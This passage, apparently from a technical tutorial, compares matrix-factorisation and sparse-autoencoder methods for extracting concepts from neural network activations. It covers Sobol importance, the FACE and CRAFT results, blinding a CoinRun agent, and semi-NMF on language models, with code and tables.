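from scipy.stats import qmc

def total_sobol(s, P, head, draws=256):
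    k = len(P)
    both = qmc.Sobol(2 * k).random(draws)
    M, fresh = both[:, :k], both[:, k:]
    run = lambda masks: np.array([head((s * m) @ P) for m in masks])
    out = run(M)
    T = np.zeros(k)
    for i in range(k):
        M_i = M.copy()
        M_i[:, i] = fresh[:, i]        # redraw the mask of concept i only
        T[i] = ((out - run(M_i)) ** 2).mean() / (2 * out.var())
    return T

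model = NMF(n_components=10, init="nndsvda", max_iter=2000).fit(V)
s = model.transform(V[:h * w])         # scores of the first photograph
T = total_sobol(s, model.components_, lambda A: class_scores(A)[0, y])
```

With ten concepts this takes 2,816 passes through the head, but none through the layers before it.

For a linear head, the formula reduces to each concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. The contributions of 4 for ear and −0.8 for grass give indices of 0.96 and 0.04. Squaring removes the sign, so the index can't show that grass counts against the class. It also turns a ratio of five to one into twenty-five to one. The plain contributions are therefore simpler and more informative after the last block of ResNet-50.

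Importance also depends on which output one measures. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) apply Sobol indices to NMF concepts but replace the class score with the probability that the network is uncertain about a picture. When a ResNet-50 misclassified a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog, the important concepts were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs for the prediction, and a wolf's head, fur and legs for the uncertainty.

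Roberts and colleagues tested these concepts by using them to choose which pictures the network should decline to classify. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 pictures, 40% of which showed things outside the network's classes. Combining the importance of each picture's strongest concept with the usual measure of uncertainty gave better accuracy on the remaining pictures than uncertainty alone (p < 10⁻⁶). Using concepts alone worked better at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones. So the concepts contain some information that the uncertainty score lacks, although this doesn't show that they cause the uncertainty.

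### Deleting and inserting concepts

The deletion and insertion tests can also check a ranking of concepts. They remove or add concepts in order of importance, so a good ranking should make the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. In the ear and grass example, deleting ear lowers the class score from 3.2 to −0.8, and then deleting grass raises it to 0 because grass counts against the class. Inserting ear raises the score from 0 to 4, and then inserting grass lowers it to 3.2.

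Fel and colleagues compared ranking concepts by Sobol index with ranking them by TCAV score, using ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Sobol rankings gave steeper curves in both tests, and still did when PCA or either of two other decompositions replaced NMF.

Two features of the comparison favour Sobol indices. First, deletion sets concept scores to zero, which is an extreme case of masking, so the ranking comes from nearly the same operation as the test. Second, TCAV reports the share of photographs in which a concept's derivative is positive. If the head is linear, that derivative has the same sign in every photograph, so each TCAV score is either 0 or 1 and all the concepts that support the class tie. At the last layer, ranking concepts by contribution would be a stronger baseline than TCAV.

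Deleting concepts one by one also relies on several assumptions:

- **A score of zero means absence.** The remaining activations may be unlike those of any photograph, such as a muzzle without a head, and the head's output on them may say little about its normal behaviour.
- **Concepts can vary separately.** The masks are independent of one another, but a muzzle seldom appears without a head.
- **Deletion removes only one concept.** Deleting ear from (2, 2, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2), which halves a channel that grass also uses.
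- **The residual doesn't matter.** Both tests work on SP, so anything the head does with U is already missing at the start.

Subtracting the concept from V instead would keep the residual, but it can produce negative values, which a layer read after its ReLU never outputs. For example, subtracting the ear concept's share from (0, 3, 0) leaves (−1, 2.5, 0).

Redundancy causes another problem. If either an ear or a muzzle is enough for an output of 1, deleting the first leaves the output unchanged, so that concept looks useless, and deleting the second then brings the output to 0. Deleting pairs as well as single concepts would reveal this, and ten concepts form only 45 pairs.

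CRAFT's check with random weights tests the concepts, not their importance. Fel and colleagues compared the three most relevant concepts for chain saws in an untrained network with those in a trained one and found that they differed drastically. Judging by eye, the extraction step therefore depends on what the network has learned. But the untrained network still had a "most relevant" concept. Total Sobol indices add up to at least 1 whenever the output varies, however slightly, so it is wise to report the size of the variation too.

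### Adding the predictions to the objective

*FACE* (2025) addresses the problem that low reconstruction error does not guarantee fidelity. NMF is fitted without using the network's head, so even a small residual can change the prediction. The softmax can make this worse when class scores are large, because a small error in the activations can then move most of the probability from one class to another.

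CRAFT's reconstruction preserved the correct label for only 40% of the train photographs that ResNet-34 had classified correctly. In other classes, such as English springers, the label stayed the same but the probabilities shifted considerably.

FACE therefore adds a penalty to the objective:

½‖V − SP‖²_F + λ KL(p‖q)

Here p contains the class probabilities computed from V, and q those computed from SP. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q), sums pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) over the classes and is zero only when p and q are equal. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), it is about 0.23, even though both give the first class the higher probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplicative updates no longer apply, so FACE uses projected gradient descent.

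The main guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart the probabilities can be:

Σ|pⱼ − qⱼ| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.67. The inequality holds for any reconstruction, including one from plain NMF, and it helps only if the divergence is small. *FACE* acknowledges that the bound depends on the divergence reached in practice. The paper also argues that the penalty makes the predictions respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts. This does not follow, because the inequality compares the predictions for V and SP but doesn't limit how they change when a score changes.

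The experiments covered ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (photographs of celebrities), with about 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each. All methods used 25 concepts. These are the results for ResNet-34:

| Images | Method | Squared error | Divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
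| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

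Lower values are better for the error and the divergence, and higher values are better for insertion and deletion, which here measure changes in accuracy. FACE has the best divergence, insertion and deletion on all three collections.

It is less clear that the penalty is responsible. When the researchers varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is as good as no penalty, and 10⁻⁵ is the value they chose for ImageNet. Stronger penalties made the divergence larger, 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵, although reducing it is their purpose. This suggests that the solver struggled with the combined objective. (The table above gives 0.220 for what appears to be the same setting, a difference the paper doesn't explain.)

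The solver may also explain the errors on CelebA. CRAFT minimises only squared error, so with the same data and number of concepts, its squared error should be no higher than that of a method with a second objective. But FACE has the lower error on CelebA, and also on all three collections with MobileNetV2. The two methods must use different crops, starting values or stopping rules, or CRAFT's solver must have stopped at a worse minimum.

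The results depend on the starting values. For photographs of golf balls, starting FACE from NNDSVD instead of random values raised its deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 and lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09.

Some evidence favours the penalty. Replacing the divergence with the squared difference between class scores lowered the ImageNet deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824, so the choice of penalty seems to have some effect. On CelebA, with λ = 10⁵, the divergence fell to about a fifth of CRAFT's, though matching only four classes is also much easier.

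A high deletion score may partly reflect how the factorisation divides the evidence among concepts, since the score is highest when deleting a single concept ruins the accuracy. The researchers also measured the inequality of the Sobol indices with the Gini index, whose maximum for 25 concepts is 0.96. FACE reached 0.947 on COCO, which is possible only if the top concept has on average at least 84% of the total importance. Squaring the contributions accounts for some of this concentration. Still, a factorisation that puts almost all the information the head uses into one concept would score very well on these measures while giving a reader very little insight into the network.

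### Whether matching the output makes better evidence

If the reconstruction SP and the original feature maps V lead to different predictions, an explanation based on SP may describe a decision the network never made. Penalising the difference between the predictions addresses this problem, but their agreement is then no longer an independent test, because the solver fits the concepts to produce that agreement.

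The penalty can wrongly move the residual's contribution into a concept, as the position (0, 3, 0) shows. With scores of (0.5, 0.5), the head gives 2 instead of 3, and this gap is a correct sign that the concepts miss something. Raising ear's score to 0.7 brings the output to exactly 3 and increases the squared error only from 6 to 6.2. But it also raises ear's contribution from 2.5 to 3.5, although the position looks no more like an ear than before.

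Factorisations with the same product, such as the different answers for the three-position matrix, all have the same divergence, so the penalty cannot be used to choose between them either.

Using the output to find concepts is therefore reasonable, but a separate test has to confirm them. The test could use new photographs, altered pictures, or a kind of behaviour not used in the fit. *FACE* reports that its top concept for rabbits is the fur on the body, while CRAFT's is the head, and takes this as a sign that the network relies on fur. Covering the fur in some photographs and the heads in others would test that claim directly. The paper also lacks a study with people, so it is unknown whether the penalty makes the concepts harder to recognise.

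### Blinding a game-playing network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested concepts by editing the network and observing how its behaviour changed. They trained a small CNN to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The game generates a new layout for each level. From a single frame, the network chooses an action and estimates its chance of completing the level. This estimate is called the *value function*.

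They worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found it easiest to interpret what the network detected. They did not factorise the activations directly. For each activation they first computed an *attribution*, its share of the value function, using *integrated gradients*. This method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values, and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. For a network output F and activations A, the attribution is

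A ∘ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0), so they divide the whole change in the output among positions and channels. Because they follow the change all the way from zero, they avoid the problem that derivatives have in the ear and muzzle example, and would give each concept 0.5.

Because attributions can be negative, Hilton and colleagues split them into positive and negative parts, stacked the two as separate rows of one matrix, and ran NMF on it. They found that this picked out more relevant features than factorising activations, because an attribution is large only if the activation affects the output. With four concepts, the directions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mix of the character and enemies moving right.

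Some attributions had unexpected signs. A buzzsaw is a hazard, but in one frame the buzzsaw concept had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because some objects tend to appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, the network could change its estimate by +1% for each, or by +3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same result. The researchers also found that in unusual frames the concepts often failed to capture a large part of the attribution. They displayed this part as a residual.

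To blind the network to a concept with direction v, written as a column, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The next layer then receives activations with everything along v removed. Unlike CRAFT's deletion, this edit acts on the real activations, including the residual. It can also damage other concepts that share channels with v. That was a minor concern here because each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. It also means that NMF mainly selected useful channels in this network and did little to combine them.

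They made one edited network for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, then tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels the character failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
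| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Blinding the network to buzzsaws made collisions with them about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may explain this increase.

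These results are much stronger evidence than a deletion curve, because the labels "buzzsaw" and "enemy moving left" led to specific predictions about how the character would fail, and those predictions could have been wrong. The factorisation used the value function, but the test measured collisions, which depend on the actions the network chooses. However, the experiment covers only two concepts in a game with few kinds of object, and both concepts were selected because they were easy to interpret.

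The blindness was also incomplete. The edited network hit visible buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, compared with 32.20% for the original network when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit achieved at most about 50% blindness on this scale before it harmed the network's other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the chosen direction does not capture.

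## Networks with negative activations, and other decompositions

A sum of non-negative terms is never below zero, so plain NMF cannot reproduce negative activations. It is therefore unsuitable for layers read before their ReLU and for the many recent networks that have no ReLU at the chosen layer. The usual replacement in these cases is semi-NMF, which lets the directions have negative weights. K-means, PCA and sparse autoencoders are alternatives for any layer.

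### What clipping discards

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU turns 2 into about 1.95, and its lowest output is about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. SiLU, a similar function, goes down to about −0.28. Much larger negative values occur between the blocks of ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, because each block, like those in transformers, adds the output of a linear layer to its input with no activation function afterwards.

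The simplest fix is to *clip* the activations, replacing every negative value with zero. If the inputs to a GELU follow a standard normal distribution, clipping its outputs removes about 2% of their sum of squares, which is usually tolerable. Clipping the inputs instead would remove half of the inputs' sum of squares.

Clipping negative activations to zero makes no difference if the next step is a ReLU, which would do the same. But a ResNet-50 block adds the output of its last convolution to the block's input before applying the ReLU, so clipping that output can change the result. For example, an output of −1 added to an input of 3 gives 2, but the clipped output gives 3. Between ConvNeXt blocks, the next layer uses the negative values directly. With activations of (2, −3) and weights of (1, 1), it computes −1, but after clipping it would compute 2.

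*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface, instead subtracts each dimension's minimum before running NMF. This shift loses no information, but it removes most of the zeros. If a channel's lowest value is −3, for example, its zeros become 3s. Many different cones then fit the data, as with the matrix to which we added 1 earlier, and non-negativity no longer favours parts. A single extreme value can also change the shift for a whole channel.

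A third option is to give each channel two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. This keeps the information and the zeros, but it doubles the width of V, and a reconstruction can wrongly make both of a channel's columns nonzero in the same row.

### Semi-NMF

*Semi-NMF* keeps the constraint on the scores and drops the one on the directions:

minimise ‖V − SP‖²_F, subject to S ≥ 0

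According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most work that applies factorisation of this kind to neural network activations now uses semi-NMF. With the scores fixed, finding the directions is an ordinary least squares problem. With the directions fixed, the coordinate descent rule from the section on solvers still works, because it never needed P to be non-negative. scikit-learn has no semi-NMF, but a basic version is short:

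```python
def semi_nmf(V, k, sweeps=500, seed=0):
    S = np.random.default_rng(seed).random((len(V), k))
    for _ in range(sweeps):
        P = np.linalg.lstsq(S, V, rcond=None)[0]   # directions, any sign
        A, G = V @ P.T, P @ P.T
        for i in range(k):                         # scores, never negative
            step = (A[:, i] - S @ G[:, i]) / (G[i, i] + 1e-12)
            S[:, i] = np.maximum(0, S[:, i] + step)
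    return S, P
```

Part of the no-cancellation argument still holds. A concept is either absent from a position or present in some positive amount, so its heat map has no negative values to interpret. But one concept can now add to a channel while another subtracts from it, so the inequality sᵢpᵢⱼ ≤ vⱼ, which was true for exact factorisations, no longer holds. A zero activation therefore no longer forces any weight to be zero.

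The five-position matrix used earlier shows the drawback. Plain NMF with two concepts has only one solution there, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Semi-NMF can also return (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3), or any of infinitely many other pairs that fit exactly. With (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3), position 1, which used to contain only the first concept, scores 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and its zero in channel 3 comes from −0.75 + 0.75.

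Requiring non-negative scores hardly limits accuracy either. Given any k directions, we can add one more, equal to minus their sum. Non-negative mixtures of these k + 1 directions can produce every signed mixture of the original k. So semi-NMF with eleven concepts can always match the error of the best ten directions with signed scores. To favour parts, it needs some other preference, such as one for sparse directions.

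Some data require directions with mixed signs. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) constructs an example in which the true directions have mixed signs and are not perpendicular. NMF cannot return mixed signs, PCA can return only perpendicular directions, and k-means centres point to where the data lie. The example is synthetic and does not show how often trained networks resemble it.

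### Semi-NMF on language models

The main evidence that semi-NMF finds useful concepts comes from language models. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Each row of the matrix describes a token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a position in an image. To keep the directions sparse, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each direction and set the rest to zero.

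Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, described each direction from the texts that scored highest on it, and the researchers then generated new sentences with and without the described concept. With 100 directions, the sentences with the concept scored higher than the neutral ones on more than three quarters of the directions. This result was about as good as that of published *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), and better than that of SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. Shafran and colleagues caution that those small SAEs were hard to train and might improve with more tuning.

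They also amplified each direction while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then rated the text's fluency and how well it expressed the concept. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs at every layer tested, and it often matched or beat a method that builds each direction from labelled examples.

A test on the days of the week is easier to interpret because it needs no rating by a language model. The directions for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the output scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Semi-NMF can therefore find components that combine in a recognisable way even though its directions may have negative weights. Shafran and colleagues did not compare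 starting values. They also used fewer than 500 directions throughout, so it is unknown how the method behaves with thousands of concepts.

### One problem, four sets of constraints

In *A Holistic Approach* (2023), Fel and colleagues write k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as the same problem of minimising ‖V − SP‖²_F, under different constraints. Statisticians call this general problem *dictionary learning*, with P as the dictionary.

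| Method | Constraint | Scores at one position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | One score is 1 and the rest are 0 | A single concept |
| PCA | Directions are perpendicular and have length 1 | Nearly all non-zero, with either sign |
| NMF | S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0 | Several positive, the rest zero |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes S from V, with at most K non-zero scores per row | A few active, usually from a large dictionary |

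On the five-position matrix, k-means with two clusters has an error of 8.5, because it must assign the mixed position (2, 2, 2) to one cluster and cannot represent (4, 2, 0) as twice (2, 1, 0). NMF with two concepts reconstructs the matrix exactly.

An SAE that has three directions but may use only one per position can also reach zero error, with the directions (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). But it then treats the position that contains both ear and grass as a third concept. A strict limit on active concepts can therefore favour a direction for a common combination over separate directions for its parts.

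Another difference is that NMF solves a least squares problem for every new position, whereas an SAE computes the scores in a single pass through its *encoder*, the small network in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the encoder's speed seems to be the main advantage of SAEs over classical dictionary learning, but that the encoder may not find the sparsest scores.

When all the photographs show the same kind of object, PCA can miss the parts they share. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so if every dog photograph contains a head, the head may add little variance and get no direction. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative values, whereas activations read after a ReLU are never negative.

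*Independent component analysis* (ICA), a related method, looks for scores that are statistically independent. The usual implementation starts from the PCA solution and only changes the axes within it, so the two methods reconstruct the data equally well, though their axes can mean quite different things. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* finds that their reconstructions match to within 0.001.

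### Reconstruction, sparsity and stability

The NMF stability scores given earlier come from a larger comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF by Fel and colleagues, who used 16,000 images per class. Each cell gives the last-layer results for ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Method | Relative error | Sparsity | Stability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 0.54 / 0.60 / 0.73 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.43 |
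| NMF | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.16 |
| K-means | 0.66 / 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.04 |

Lower is better for the error and the stability score. The paper defines sparsity as the share of scores that are not zero, but k-means could not reach 0.95 under that definition, so the column must give the share that are zero. A value of 0.95 for k-means implies 20 concepts. On ResNet-50, NMF uses about 11 of its 20 concepts at once, which is a lot for a reader to follow in an explanation. On the other two networks it uses six or seven.

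NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 above PCA's, while the error of k-means is 0.11 to 0.12 above PCA's. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF has the best balance and use it for the rest of the paper. NMF is a reasonable choice for someone who wants mixtures of concepts, but k-means is more stable on all three networks.

The stability scores probably make PCA look less stable than it is, because they use cosines, which favour methods with non-negative directions. A PCA direction can also flip sign between runs, giving a cosine of −1, and the paper does not mention correcting for this.

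EfficientNetV2 normally uses SiLU, so its activations can be slightly negative. The paper also doesn't explain how the activations were prepared for NMF.

The table does not include SAEs. The 2023 paper shows only the top image crops from one SAE for the class "rabbit", and that SAE had ten outputs, far fewer than people now associate with the method. The paper therefore provides no measurements for choosing between NMF and an SAE.

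### Newer comparisons on vision models

Later work found that SAEs are unstable. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues report that identical SAEs trained on similar data can learn sharply different dictionaries. When they changed the random seed for a TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest scores, the average cosine between matched directions was only 0.5, according to *FaCT*. The same paper gives 0.925 for semi-NMF.

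*FaCT* reports higher agreement on DenseNet-121, a CNN, with 0.76 for an SAE in the second of its four blocks and 0.70 for one in the last. But these runs differed by design only in the number of active concepts (8, 16 or 32), not in their seeds. If they shared starting values, that alone could have raised the agreement, as it did in Brzozowski and Chung's experiment.

To improve stability, the archetypal SAE requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule, and Fel and colleagues found that it reconstructs activations as well as the best SAEs they tested. For photographs of rabbits, it separated ears, body, face and paws, while the ordinary TopK SAE gave less distinct concepts.

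A strict archetypal SAE makes each concept direction a weighted average of activations, which cannot be negative after a ReLU. If its scores are also non-negative, it satisfies both constraints of NMF, and it adds a limit on the number of active concepts. It cannot place a direction outside the data, so on the three-position matrix that had many exact answers, it could return (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) but not (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Similarly, if the photographs contain no nearly pure example of an ear, it cannot find a pure ear direction.

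Simple clustering also remains competitive. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses *bisecting k-means* for its trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. This method repeatedly splits one cluster in two until it has the desired number. In the paper's illustration from a single class, grasshoppers, the top clusters showed antennae, eyes and bodies, while the top SAE concepts were harder to name.

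### Concept cones

None of these measures shows whether a dictionary contains the concepts that people care about. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (December 2025) proposes a way to check. It defines a dictionary's *concept cone* as the set of all non-negative mixtures of the dictionary's directions, the same kind of cone that we drew around the data earlier. The paper claims that every method it compares produces such a cone. This is true of all of them except PCA, whose scores can be negative.

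The paper uses *concept bottleneck models* as a reference. These first predict labelled attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those attributes alone. Each attribute has its own direction in the layer. If another method has found the same concepts without labels, its cone should contain these directions, at least approximately.

*Coverage* measures this. For each labelled direction w, one finds non-negative amounts a that minimise

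‖w − aP‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where λ favours using few directions. Coverage is the sum of the squared lengths of the approximations aP, divided by the same sum for the labelled directions. With the dictionary (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) and no penalty, the labelled direction (3, 2, 1) has a coverage of 1. For (0, 1, 0), the best approximation is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the coverage is one third.

The paper also measures *alignment*, which averages how closely each SAE concept correlates with its best-matching labelled concept, both in direction and in scores. A third measure, R², records how well a linear formula can predict the labelled scores from the SAE's scores. As a check, the researchers compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones that had random weights. These are the results for ResNet-50:

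| Images | SAE | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Random dictionaries score far better on coverage. The cone of thousands of random directions contains much of the space, including most labelled directions. The same would happen with NMF if k equalled the number of channels, because the channels themselves would cover every non-negative direction perfectly. The paper acknowledges that coverage means little on its own and recommends reading all the measures together.

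Even so, standard SAEs score higher on coverage than TopK SAEs, 0.73 against 0.25 on birds with ResNet-50. A random dictionary reaches 0.65 there, so I would give that difference little weight. R² is more informative on ImageNet than on birds, where random scores predict the labels nearly as well as trained ones.

The main experiments cover six kinds of SAE, but the measures also apply to NMF because solving for a is a non-negative least squares problem. Coverage should be lower for NMF because labelled directions often have negative weights, and an NMF cone contains no such directions. For example, no NMF dictionary can exceed a coverage of 0.5 for the labelled direction (1, 0, −1).

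### Which method to choose

The choice of decomposition depends first on the sign of the activations. After a ReLU, plain NMF applies directly. After a GELU or SiLU, clipping negative values to zero is usually good enough, provided one reports the share of the sum of squares this removes and checks that the predictions barely change. If negative values are large, semi-NMF is the closest replacement, preferably with sparse directions and several random starts.

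NMF is the best default for finding perhaps five to 25 concepts in a few dozen to a few thousand photographs of one class. It can describe an ear in front of grass as both ear and grass, its error is close to PCA's, and people in the ICE study recognised its concepts far more often than PCA's.

K-means suits someone who mainly wants to sort image regions into groups repeatably. In the same study, people recognised its concepts almost as well as NMF's in two of three settings. K-means is a poor choice when the amount of a concept matters or when most positions contain several concepts.

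PCA is worth running first, even if nobody looks at its directions, because it takes seconds and its error shows how much of the gap between V and SP comes from having only k directions and how much from the sign constraints. It also had the best fidelity in ICE's tests, so it is a good choice for compressing a layer without interpreting it.

An SAE has the clearest advantage over NMF when one dictionary has to cover many classes. Separate NMF runs for each class do not share directions, and a single run over all classes would need a k so large that it could fit the data without finding any concepts. An SAE avoids this by limiting how many concepts are active at once.

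But SAEs need far more data. A dictionary twice as large as the last layer of ResNet-50 has 4,096 directions. The 300 dog photographs provide 14,700 positions, fewer than four per direction, while the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet provide about 15,000 per direction. Even with enough images, it is worth training the SAE with several seeds and keeping the concepts that recur, or using the archetypal version if the dictionary has to stay the same from one run to the next.

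Methods that learn from labels are better than any of these decompositions for finding a concept that one can already name and collect examples of. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they often detect such concepts better than SAEs do, and they need no choice of k.
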